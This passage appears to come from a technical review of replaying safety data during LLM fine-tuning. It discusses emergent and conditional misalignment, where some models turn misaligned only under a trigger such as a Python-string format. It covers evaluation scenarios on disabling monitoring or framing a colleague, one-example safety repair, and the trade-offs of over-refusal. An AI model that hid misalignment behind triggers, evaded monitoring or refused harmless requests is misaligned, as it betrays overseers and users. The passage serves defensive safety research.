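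Differences in response length within the training data can also produce misleading results. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a small number of correct examples, even from a different domain, could repair a misaligned model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that almost immediate repair depended largely on differences in response length. Once the lengths were comparable, models became susceptible to repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A selected replay set may also differ in length from an unselected one, so a fair test of perplexity gaps would use sets matched on length.

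More seriously, ordinary data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. Cutting the insecure code to 20% of the mixture lowered the rate only to 22.3%.

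Harmless examples in the same format as the harmful ones didn't solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% for poisonous fish dishes and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Safe fish recipes would be the obvious examples to replay. A ranking of general instructions by perplexity gap isn't especially likely to select them, because it compares the models without any cue from the customer's data. Dubiński and colleagues apply the same warning to Interleaving++, though they didn't test it.

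### Replaying a model's descriptions of itself

Emergent misalignment may damage a model's sense of its own character more than its ability to answer ordinary questions. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, found that most of their misaligned models gave inconsistent and often false answers when asked "Who are you?" They therefore tried replaying self-reports, a model's answers to questions about itself.

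Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) found that training on such preferences can make a model misaligned even though nothing in the data is obviously harmful. Tagade and colleagues averaged four measures of misalignment: false answers on a truthfulness test, bad answers to the eight standard questions, and willingness to disable monitoring or frame a colleague in two workplace scenarios. Fine-tuning raised this average from 0.03 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

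They then mixed in either self-reports or benign instruction data, as 1% to 33% of the training mix. Self-reports generally reduced misalignment more than benign data did, but the paper shows the results only in charts. The largest share also requires a lot of extra data, because it adds one example for every two in the original dataset. That is ten times the main budget in the Interleaving++ experiments.

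The result suggests that the subject of an ordinary example can matter, but it comes from one model and one dataset. Self-reports also differ from instruction data in ways other than subject. If GPT-4.1 wrote the self-reports and another source wrote the benign answers, the self-reports' more familiar style could explain part of their advantage. Replaying GPT-4.1's own answers to ordinary questions would separate the effect of style from the effect of subject. Tagade and colleagues describe the comparison data only as benign, so the experiment doesn't show that self-reports would work better than examples chosen by perplexity gap.

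The benefit also depended on the kind of damage. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 still described itself correctly, and interventions based on self-description worked less well. Fine-tuning a clean GPT-4.1 on self-reports from a misaligned copy made it slightly more misaligned than the copy, so a developer who wants to replay self-reports should collect them from the original model, before any fine-tuning on customer data.

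## How few examples are enough

Most selection methods pick hundreds of safety examples, but *Safety at One Shot* reports that one can restore a model's safety after fine-tuning has damaged it. With *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) kept a model safe during fine-tuning using only 20. If any 20 refusals are enough, there is little reason to choose them carefully. However, repairing a model is easier than protecting it during fine-tuning, and both methods did worse when other researchers tried them.

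### Repair with a single refusal

*Safety at One Shot* fine-tunes chat models on harmful data, ordinary tasks or both, then trains each model on a single example, the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" with a short refusal. This training makes ten passes over the example at a learning rate of 0.00002. Each pass is one training step, so the repair takes ten steps and a minute or two on a GPU.

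They tested four open models and GPT-4.1, which got ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many. These are the attack success rates on the 330 HEx-PHI prompts for three of the open models:

| Attack success (%), before → after repair | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 98.8 → 10.0 |
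| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 17.0 | 100.0 → 10.6 |
| Maths problems | 7.6 → 0.0 | 29.4 → 16.4 | 14.5 → 9.1 |
| Maths and 1,000 harmful examples | 98.8 → 0.0 | 99.1 → 17.9 | 99.7 → 10.6 |
| Chat summaries | 30.9 → 0.0 | 45.2 → 18.5 | 33.9 → 10.3 |

The repair worked even when the harmful data included a harmful answer to the same question about security checks. Scores on database queries, maths and summaries never fell by more than 0.3 points. Ten passes were also enough for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

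Every repaired model in the table was safer than the original. Attacks on the repaired Mistral, for example, succeeded 16 to 19% of the time, compared with 23.6% before any fine-tuning. The repaired models therefore refused more than the originals did, and some of the extra refusals could be of harmless requests, but the paper doesn't report results on an over-refusal benchmark.

### Fourteen refusals compared

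The researchers used bilevel selection to choose the example from 256 refusals. The outer objective rewards a repaired model for matching the original model on harmful prompts and the fine-tuned model on task prompts. They used the same example for every model and attack, so a developer wouldn't have to repeat the search. Trying all 256 refusals would also be feasible. At 0.02 GPU-hours each, the repairs would take about 5 GPU-hours, plus the time to test them.

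One experiment tested whether the choice of refusal matters. Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, then repaired with 14 different refusals, one at a time. GPT-4 graded the model's answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful).

| Subject of the single refusal | Attack success (%) | Harmfulness score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| General 1: bypassing security checks | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| General 2: doing something harmful or illegal | 0.0 | 1.00 |
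| General 3: causing damage | 0.3 | 1.02 |
| Illegal activity | 0.6 | 1.10 |
| Privacy violation | 1.2 | 1.28 |
| Fraud and deception | 3.0 | 1.36 |
| Physical harm | 3.3 | 1.51 |
| Child abuse content | 3.3 | 1.62 |
| Political campaigning | 5.8 | 1.73 |
| Adult content | 8.2 | 1.82 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 12.4 | 1.95 |
| Economic harm | 12.4 | 2.07 |
| Tailored financial advice | 15.2 | 2.31 |
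| Malware | 16.4 | 2.61 |
| No repair | 95.2 | 4.90 |

Each refusal undid most of the damage. With the malware refusal, attack success fell to 16.4%. It would have stayed near 87% if that refusal had protected only against malware requests, which make up one eleventh of the test. Across the 11 category refusals, attack success averaged 7.4%.

Still, the choice of examples mattered. An attack success rate of 16.4% means 54 harmful answers, while the best two refusals resulted in none. That difference is far too large to be sampling error.

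The paper concludes that general refusals work better than specific ones, but the evidence is weak. With one example per category, the effect of the subject can't be separated from the effect of the wording. Bypassing security checks also isn't a very general request, and it is close to the malware category, which did worst.

A second comparison used the best single example from each of three public datasets and answers from four models. Attack success after repair was 0.0% to 0.9% on the two Llama models, 14.1% to 19.6% on Mistral and 9.8% to 11.7% on Qwen. Chance could explain most of the differences within these ranges. Two of the four answers attributed to models repeat dataset answers word for word, so the examples may be less varied than they seem.

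The most surprising example comes from Anthropic's dataset. The user says "Tell me something bad", and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand. This reply is hardly a refusal, yet it brought both Llama models to 0.0%. The researchers argue that what matters is the meaning of the refusal, but this result suggests that almost any short reply that doesn't comply could work, since a confused model also scores as safe on a test made up of harmful prompts.

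### Does a low-rank gradient explain it?

The paper's explanation is that safety depends on only a few directions in parameter space, so one example can cover them. The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and singular value decomposition splits it into directions ordered by strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 strongest directions accounted for 92% of the squared size of the refusal's gradient.

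But any short example has a gradient with few directions. If a layer multiplies the vector $x_t$ at each token $t$ by a matrix $W$, the gradient over $n$ tokens is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \delta_t\, x_t^\top ,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the gradient at the layer's output. Each term has rank 1, so the total rank can't exceed the number of tokens. This would be equally true of a short maths problem, and the paper gives no figures for ordinary examples of the same length.

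The researchers also found an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 between the directions in a general refusal's gradient and those in the pool's average gradient. This measure ignores sign, so two exactly opposite gradients would have an overlap of 1 even though one would undo the other. The overlap also increases with the number of the pool's directions included, which the paper doesn't report. Measuring the overlap for the malware refusal would have been a useful check, because that refusal worked worst.

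A theorem in the paper shows that, under certain assumptions, the number of steps needed to learn the repair example doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The theorem covers only the loss on that one example. Surprisingly, hundreds of other prompts improve too. Their improvement depends on the dot product $g_h \cdot g_s$ between their gradients and the refusal's.

The best evidence that one refusal is enough to repair a damaged model comes from an experiment that changed the weights directly. The researchers took the gradient of a single refusal, multiplied its 20 strongest directions by a coefficient, and added only those to the model's weights. Safety recovered when the coefficient was about 1, but above 1.2 the model began to refuse harmless requests and its task performance fell quickly.

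Guo and colleagues argue for another explanation, in which a damaged model still detects harmful requests but this detection no longer triggers a refusal. Copying the aligned model's final-layer hidden state into the damaged model restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal words over compliant ones. Making responses start with "I'm sorry", without further training, cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in a Llama model given 256 examples of extra safety training, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in a model given about 10,000.

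On this account, one example only has to make refusal more likely when the model already recognises harm, not teach it what is harmful. That would explain why such different refusals all helped. The account also implies that one example would do much less for a model without earlier safety training, like the one Bianchi and colleagues taught to refuse with hundreds of examples.

### A retest with lower task accuracy

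Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, tried one-example repair on models fine-tuned for 12 harmless tasks. The averages were:

| Average over 12 tasks (%) | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Llama-3-8B, repaired | Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | Qwen2-7B, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, BeaverTails | 22.4 | 0.7 | 19.2 | 4.9 |
| Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 22.2 | 2.3 | 30.8 | 6.6 |
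| Task accuracy | 69.3 | 54.0 | 73.0 | 66.6 |

The repair again made the models much safer, but accuracy fell by more than 5 points on six tasks for Llama and three for Qwen. Llama's score on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, dropped from 86.6% to 18.8%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model had probably stopped choosing an option. Accuracy didn't change on other tasks, such as yes-or-no reading questions.

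Aliev and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and they don't say which refusal or training settings they used. Poor settings may explain part of the loss. But the original paper measured task performance after fine-tuning on only three datasets, so its finding that repair barely reduces it may not hold more widely.

A repair can also restore a model's refusals of harmful prompts while making it refuse many harmless ones. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes a different repair, which adds a refusal direction to the hidden states of a damaged Qwen model. The repaired model refused 98% of harmful prompts, compared with 99% for the original, but it also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, while the original refused none. According to the comparison of repair methods in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), work on one-example repair rarely reports over-refusal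 or capability alongside attack success.

### Why repair needs fewer examples than replay

During repair, all ten steps train on the refusal at full weight, and no task gradient opposes it. If a developer instead mixes one refusal into 1,000 task examples, its weight $\lambda$ is about 0.001. Suppose $g_h \cdot g_T = -0.2$ and $g_h \cdot g_s = 2$. The refusal then contributes $0.001 \times 2 = 0.002$, which is a hundredth of what is needed to offset the damage of 0.2.

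The one-example result is therefore not evidence that replaying one refusal would protect a model during fine-tuning, which the researchers didn't test. Typical replay budgets are much larger. *GR-SAP* (2026) replays synthetic safety data, by default as 10% of the training examples, which the researchers describe as relatively small. Chen and colleagues varied the budget for their projection method and got the lowest attack success with safety data equal to 3% to 5% of the task data. Adding more made the results slightly worse.

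### Twenty examples during fine-tuning

SafeGrad, which uses the gradient surgery mentioned earlier, protects a model while it trains on data that includes harmful examples. Whenever the task gradient $g_T$ conflicts with the gradient $g_S$ of a batch of safety examples, it replaces $g_T$ with

$$g_T' = g_T - \frac{g_T \cdot g_S}{\lVert g_S \rVert^2}\, g_S .$$

The model then moves against $g_T' + \rho\, g_S$, where $\rho$ is 1 by default.

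Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 examples. Nine tenths were film reviews to classify, and the rest were harmful requests with harmful answers. Their harmfulness score is the percentage of unsafe answers to 1,000 BeaverTails prompts. It was 51.0% with no defence and 16.7% when they mixed in 100 safety examples at random. SafeGrad did much better with far fewer:

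| Safety examples | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (%) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Film-review accuracy (%) | 93.8 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.6 | 93.7 |

All the differences in harmful answers are small enough to be chance.

SafeGrad trains the model on the same 20 safety examples many times. A run has 1,000 steps, and every step includes a batch of safety examples. If these batches contain ten examples, like the task batches, each safety example appears 500 times and each task example ten times. SafeGrad reduces the number of refusals someone has to write and check, but not the amount of training on them.

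The surgery may matter less than this extra weight. When a quarter of the data was harmful, the average cosine between the safety and task gradients was only −0.05. If both gradients have length 1, adding them without surgery lowers the safety loss at a rate of $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$, and surgery raises this to 1. Without surgery, the safety loss would rise only if the safety gradient were less than a twentieth as long as the task gradient. On clean data the cosine was 0.02, so there was usually no conflict to remove. Testing the same safety loss and weight without surgery would settle the question, but Yi and colleagues don't do this.

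### Why the loss changes the number needed

With ten examples, SafeGrad's harmfulness score was 4.6% when the model learned to match the original model's outputs and 31.5% when it learned from written refusals with the ordinary loss. Yi and colleagues report that the ordinary loss needs at least 100 examples for comparable safety.

Matching the outputs is a form of logit distillation. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities, $q$, and the current model's, $p$. The gradient with respect to the output scores is $p - q$ for matching and $p - e$ for the ordinary loss, where $e$ is a vector with a 1 for the token in the written answer and 0 for every other token.

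Suppose the written refusal begins with "I", and harmful training has made "Sure" more likely as the first word:

| First word | Original $q$ | Current $p$ | Ordinary loss, $p - e$ | Matching, $p - q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| "Sorry" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| "Sure" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. The ordinary loss makes "Sorry" less likely, even though that word also begins a refusal. Matching makes both refusal openings more likely and moves "Sure" back towards its original probability. Yi and colleagues attribute the difference to the richer information that matching provides.

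Repetition probably matters too, because a model trained with the ordinary loss can memorise ten written refusals. Once it does, $p$ is close to $e$, the gradient almost disappears, and the examples offer little protection even if the model has started to comply with other harmful requests. It is harder to satisfy the matching loss by memorising a few sentences, because the model must also keep the original probabilities of all the alternatives. More examples also make memorising harder, which would explain why the ordinary loss eventually catches up. Measuring the loss on refusals outside the replay set would test this, but the paper doesn't report it.

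Matching requires a copy of the original model. In one comparison, it used 27.7 GB-hours (memory use multiplied by training time), compared with 14.4 for SafeGrad with the ordinary loss and 7.3 for plain fine-tuning. Model-written refusals cost almost nothing, so using about twice the compute to save 90 examples makes sense only if each example needs expensive human review. However, matching may also be safer at the same budget. With more harmful data, 4.4% of answers were harmful with matching, compared with 11.7% with the ordinary loss.

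### SafeGrad in harder tests

Chen and colleagues used SafeGrad as a baseline in their experiments with attacked task data. The first three rows of this table show averages over four attacks, and the last two show results for the BeaverTails attack only.

| Attack success (%) | Original model | No defence | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, maths | 19.0 | 87.9 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, maths | 30.6 | 91.4 | 71.8 |
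| Qwen-2.5-7B, science questions | 19.0 | 40.3 | 20.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, film reviews | 25.8 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, code | 25.8 | 65.2 | 35.0 |

Chen and colleagues judge answers more strictly, which explains part of the gap between these results and the original ones. The film-review row most closely matches Yi and colleagues' experiments, where SafeGrad averaged 5.8% on the same model. SafeGrad scored 33.4% in that row, but the model already scored 25.8% before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning added only about 8 points.

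Strict judging can't explain the Llama result, which is 41 points worse than the original model's. In the worst case, an attack built from questions, attack success was 98.4% with SafeGrad and 99.8% with no defence. The training was much more demanding than in Yi and colleagues' tests. The learning rate was five times as high, and the maths dataset has over 7,000 problems before any additions. The paper doesn't report how many safety examples SafeGrad had or which loss it used, so poor settings could also have contributed.

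SafeGrad did much better on Qwen-3-8B, where it cut attack success from 76.4% to 16.6% in one maths test. The results vary too much to treat 20 examples as a general minimum. Yi and colleagues got that number from one small model, one easy task and a fairly short training run.

### Interchangeable examples or narrow tests?

Some evidence suggests that refusals are interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues' gradient measurements suggest that similar refusals push a model in similar directions, and each refusal in the repair experiment reduced attack success by at least 80%. If a model only needs a stronger tendency to refuse, most refusals will help and additional ones will mostly be redundant.

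But these tests would miss many important differences between safety examples. Yi and colleagues took their harmful training data, safety examples and test prompts from versions of the same dataset, so even a few randomly chosen refusals would tend to resemble the harmful data. Chen and colleagues used a more varied pool and found that a much larger replay set could still work poorly. Even with projection, the safety examples least similar to the fine-tuning data protected the model far less than a random set of the same size.

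Many of the repaired Llama models also scored exactly 0.0%, so their scores can't be used to rank the examples that produced them. A refusal example that makes the model refuse everything would get the same perfect score as one that preserves helpful answers to harmless questions.

A better test would draw many random sets of ten from the same pool, replay each with the same weight, and compare attack success and over-refusal across the sets. For now, the best guide to the size of the effect is the spread among the 11 category refusals, whose attack success rates have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points. If the effect of a set were the average of its refusals' individual effects, the standard deviation across random sets of ten would be only about $5.8/\sqrt{10} \approx 1.8$ points. Careful selection would then matter much less for ten examples than for one, at least when repairing a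 model that can already refuse.

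## Mixing refusals with harmless requests, and training on answers or on logits

The same replay set can produce very different models, depending on whether the developer trains on the written answers or, with logit distillation, on the original model's output scores. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the two methods on a fixed replay set.

### One replay set, four training conditions

Their replay set has 500 examples from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Of these, 350 are refusals of harmful requests and 150 are answers to harmless ones. The researchers kept only the harmful requests that the original model refused and the harmless ones it answered. However, the responses they trained on came from WildJailbreak, not from the original model.

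Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were fine-tuned with LoRA on three tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, plus the same 500 safety examples, which made up about 9% of the training data. Training made three passes over each task's data, so each model saw every safety example nine times.

The loss is

$$L = L_T + \beta L_R + \alpha D_R .$$

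$L_T$ is the ordinary loss on the task data, $L_R$ is the ordinary loss on the written safety answers, and $D_R$ is the average squared difference between the current and original models' output scores on those answers. The four conditions are:

- **No replay:** $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 0$
- **Written answers:** $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$
- **Logit distillation:** $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$
- **Both:** $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1$

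The training code averages $L_T$ and $L_R$ separately within each minibatch. If a minibatch contains one safety example, that example counts as much as all the task examples combined, rather than as much as one of them, as it would in ordinary mixing. The condition with written answers is therefore a much stronger treatment than adding 9% safety data in the usual way.

### Attack success and over-refusal together

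The researchers measured attack success on 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, and over-refusal on 250 XSTest prompts and 500 harder ones from OR-Bench. These are averages over three task orders:

| Final model (%) | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: XSTest refusals | Mistral: OR-Bench refusals | Llama: attack success | Llama: XSTest refusals | Llama: OR-Bench refusals |
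|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Written answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Logit distillation | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

On Mistral, training on written answers cut the attack success rate to 51.1 points below the original model's but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench by 53.4 points. Logit distillation changed the two rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points, respectively. Three runs with different random seeds, all on one task order, gave similar results. In a smaller test on Gemma-2-9B, the model refused 91.6% of OR-Bench prompts after training on written answers and 82.4% after distillation, compared with 79.0% for the original model.

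These figures use the original model as the baseline, but a developer who has to fine-tune anyway is choosing between replay and no replay. Compared with no replay, distillation lowered Mistral's attack success by 22.9 points and raised OR-Bench refusals by 14.2 points. Training on written answers lowered attack success by 68.6 points and raised refusals by 62.5. Distillation therefore achieved a third of the safety gain with a little under a quarter of the increase in refusals. That is a better ratio, but the advantage is smaller than when the original model is the baseline.

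The original model matters because distillation can preserve its faults along with its safety. Llama refused 72.4% of the harmless OR-Bench requests before any fine-tuning, 11.1% after training on the tasks alone, and 74.9% with distillation.

Combining the two losses worked best on Llama. Attack success was about the same as with written answers alone, and XSTest refusals fell from 24.9% to 10.5%. On Mistral, the combination also reduced over-refusal, but attack success rose from 1.0% to 7.1%.

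The researchers describe the two effects on attack success as non-additive, which was almost unavoidable. Written answers alone lowered Mistral's rate by 68.6 points, and subtracting that from distillation's 46.7% would give a negative rate. The XSTest result is more informative because the two increases in refusals could have been additive. Adding them would predict a refusal rate of about 33% on Mistral, but the combined model's rate was 17.3%.

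Task scores do not reflect these differences in refusals. Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four conditions, even though it refused between 3.9% and 66.4% of harmless OR-Bench requests, depending on the condition.

### Why matching the logits changes so little

At the start of fine-tuning, the current model is the original model, so $D_R$ and its gradient are both zero. Distillation has no effect until training on the task changes the output scores, and then it pulls them back toward the original model's. Training on written answers, by contrast, changes the scores from the first step. If the original model gives a probability of 0.6 to the first word of a written refusal, the gradient on that word's score is $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$, so training raises the probability above 0.6. The model then also becomes more likely to refuse other requests, both harmful ones that the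 original model would have answered and harmless ones.

The two losses also differ in strength, which the equal coefficients hide. Suppose that the original model begins its answer with "I" with probability 0.70 and "Sure" with probability 0.10. Fine-tuning then lowers the score for "I" by 2 and raises the score for "Sure" by 2. The probabilities become 0.09 and 0.71, so the model has almost certainly stopped refusing. The ordinary loss on "I" rises from 0.36 to 2.39. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the average squared difference is only

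$$\frac{2^2 + 2^2}{32{,}000} = 0.00025 .$$

Distillation kept both models close to their original behaviour, so fine-tuning probably shifts many scores at once. However, the experiment compares heavily weighted training on written answers with distillation of unknown strength. A smaller $\beta$ might give a model with low attack success and much less over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't vary either coefficient, so the results don't show that training on written answers always causes this much over-refusal.

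*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) introduced this form of distillation for image classifiers and called it dark experience replay. The method stores each old image with the network's output scores instead of the image's label. The scores carry more information than a label, such as the fact that a handwritten 2 can look like a 3. The method matches scores rather than probabilities because converting scores to probabilities loses some of that information. The paper also proposed a version that adds training on the labels, in case the stored scores came from a moment when the network was badly biased. In safety replay, training on the written answers can similarly compensate for bad scores from the original model.

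Distillation appears to work much better when the original model is safer. Alssum and colleagues applied dark experience replay to a LLaMA2-7B model that they had just trained on 10,000 safety examples. When 10% of the new data was harmful, attack success was between 1.7% and 5.9% on three tasks, compared with 5.8% to 7.2% for ordinary mixing. On maths problems, attack success was only 4.8% even with 30% harmful data, and with 10% harmful data, reducing the replay set from 250 examples to 50 raised it only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

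Over-refusal in those experiments was 8.9% to 16.1%, compared with about 1% after fine-tuning without a defence. Alssum and colleagues don't give the rate before fine-tuning, so some of the over-refusal may be inherited from the original model, as it was on Llama 3. They also tried matching the original model's hidden states on the customer's data, without safety examples. Over-refusal was then at most 3.0%, but attack success on maths rose from 2.7% to 55.6% when the harmful share of the data doubled to 20%.

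Du and colleagues' defence preserves a model's refusal direction, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that this direction is a poor guide to choosing a training target. On Mistral, the direction had a cosine similarity of 0.976 with the original after distillation and 0.718 after training on written answers, yet the model trained on written answers was by far the safer of the two.

### The order of the tasks

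Without replay, the attack success rate after training on all three tasks depended heavily on their order. Across the six orders, it ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% on Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% on Llama. The rates were highest when the science questions came last. On Llama, those 5,000 questions raised attack success by 4.6 points when they came first and by 13 to 22 points when they came last.

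Replay using both losses eliminated most of this variation. Attack success ended between 6.2% and 8.8% on Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% on Llama, whatever the order, which is reassuring for developers who can't predict what a model will learn next. The results also suggest caution about tailoring a replay set to a single task, because a similarity or conflict score computed on the original model may not reflect the damage that the same task does two stages later.

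### Which harmless requests to include

The main experiments use 500 safety examples in a 70:30 ratio. A side test on Mistral changed the ratio to 50:50 for two task orders, with both losses. OR-Bench refusals fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other. Attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%. The drop in over-refusal is much too large to be sampling error, but the rise in attack success is uncertain with only 240 prompts.

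The total stayed at 500, so the 50:50 set has 100 fewer refusals as well as 100 more harmless requests, and either change could have helped. The model still refused about half of the harmless OR-Bench requests, compared with 13.0% for the original model, and XSTest refusals hardly changed. Adding more examples of this type may be an inefficient way to prevent over-refusal.

The choice of harmless requests probably explains part of the problem. The replay set takes its harmful requests from WildJailbreak's plain category and its harmless ones from the adversarial category, which contains elaborate prompts written in the style of attempts to trick a chatbot. A model could learn to refuse short, direct questions about sensitive subjects and answer long, convoluted ones. XSTest and OR-Bench consist largely of the short, direct kind. Replaying plain harmless requests would test this explanation,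 but the researchers didn't try it.

Two experiments on safety training support matching the harmless requests to the harmful ones, though neither involved replay. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) rewrote each harmful training request to remove only the harm, so that a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. They then trained a version of Llama 3 without safety guardrails on refusals plus either 248 of these rewritten requests or about 22,000 Alpaca examples. The model refused 59.2% of the hard OR-Bench requests when trained with the rewritten set and 99.9% when trained with Alpaca. Attack success on HEx-PHI was 2.1% with the rewritten set and 0.0% with Alpaca.

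That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The model trained with Alpaca also refused 96% of school maths problems, which suggests that the ordinary examples had too little weight in training. A better test in the same paper varied how closely the rewritten requests resembled the harmful ones. Refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 21.1% with the closest matches to 60.3% with the loosest, while attack success on a different test set fell from 8.0% to 4.2%. Closer matches therefore reduce refusals of ordinary requests, but they also weaken some refusals that the model should keep.

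López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, found a better trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other questions about politics. Adding about 5,000 harmless counterparts of the harmful requests cut refusals of harmless political requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%.

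The source of the helpful answers mattered too. López-Ávila and colleagues paired about 5,000 harmless requests with either another model's answers or Qwen's own. The model refused 15.2% of XSTest prompts after training with the other model's answers and 5.2% with Qwen's own, though the latter led to slightly more unsafe responses elsewhere. Both versions trained the model to match the original Qwen's output probabilities, so the text itself made a difference. But the researchers had checked only Qwen's own answers for needless refusals, which may account for some of the gain.

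### Examples the original model gets wrong

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's filter removed every harmful request that the original model answered. *GR-SAP* instead deliberately adds such requests. It calls a request difficult if the original model answers it unsafely and easy if the model answers it safely. Fewer than a tenth of the requests in its safety pool are difficult, but they make up half of the replay set when there are enough of them. *GR-SAP* keeps the model's own answers to easy requests and replaces its answers to difficult ones with new refusals.

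The researchers tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with safety examples making up 10% of the training data. The harmfulness score is the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over five tasks and four sets of harmful prompts. It was 3.7% before fine-tuning and 6.3% after fine-tuning without replay. Replaying only easy examples gave 5.0%, and including difficult examples with refusals gave 0.6%. On OLMo2, which was already very safe, the two kinds of replay set gave 0.55% and 0.50%, so difficulty made almost no difference.

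A short calculation explains why the easy examples did so little. As in the SafeGrad comparison, the ordinary loss has gradient $p - e_y$ for a training answer with token $y$, and matching the original model's probabilities $q$ has gradient $p - q$. If the original model wrote the answer, $y$ is a random draw from $q$, and the two gradients are equal on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[\,p - e_y\,] = p - q .$$

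Training a model on its own answers is a noisy form of distillation that mostly preserves its existing behavior. Removing the unsafe answers changes the training target only slightly, since there are few of them.

Difficulty may not be the main reason that the difficult examples worked so well, because that set also has more explicit refusals. *GR-SAP* obtains refusals of difficult requests by telling the model that they are harmful and asking it to refuse, while easy examples can have any safe answer, including one that engages with the request. Pham and colleagues found that refusals protect most per example. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results add to the doubt, since written refusals of easy requests were enough to cut Mistral's attack success from 52.1% to 1.0%. Comparing explicit refusals of easy requests with explicit refusals of difficult ones would show how much difficulty contributes.

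Some difficult requests shouldn't get refusals. One example in the paper asks for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel. Llama 3 agrees to write it, the safety classifier marks the answer as unsafe, and the pipeline replaces it with a refusal. Many people would consider the original answer better. The researchers didn't measure over-refusal, so part of the fall to 0.6% could come from refusing requests like this one.

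They also compared the equal split only with having no difficult examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether half is better than a tenth or nine tenths. They did vary the overall share of safety data from 0% to 30% and found that 10% worked best. After training on maths problems, Llama 3 gave unsafe answers on the hardest test set 0.9% of the time with 10% safety data and 8.1% with 30%.

The paper suggests that too much safety data adds noise. The difficult examples may instead have run out. Replaying safety data equal to 30% of the maths data takes about 2,150 examples, half of them difficult. The pool began with about 19,500 requests before filtering, and fewer than a tenth were difficult. If easy examples filled the remaining places, they would have pulled the model back towards its original behaviour, and the original Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 10.5% of the same prompts. The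 paper doesn't report what each replay set contained, so this is only a guess.

### Safety data from elsewhere

*GR-SAP* also compared its data with two public safety datasets, each making up 10% of the training data. The researchers first removed every example labelled unsafe in those datasets.

| Harmful answers after fine-tuning (%) | No safety data | BeaverTails | Aegis | *GR-SAP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
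| OLMo2 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 | 6.3 | 31.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.4 | 42.2 | 11.8 | 10.7 |
| Mistral | 45.5 | 43.4 | 12.8 | 13.7 |

Replaying BeaverTails left three of the four models much less safe than using no replay. *DataRx* and Liu and colleagues also had trouble with this dataset, but this test covered four models and five harmless tasks, each repeated three times. Replaying Aegis helped every model except OLMo2. OLMo2's developers publish its training data, so the researchers could also replay its original safety examples, which gave 0.6%.

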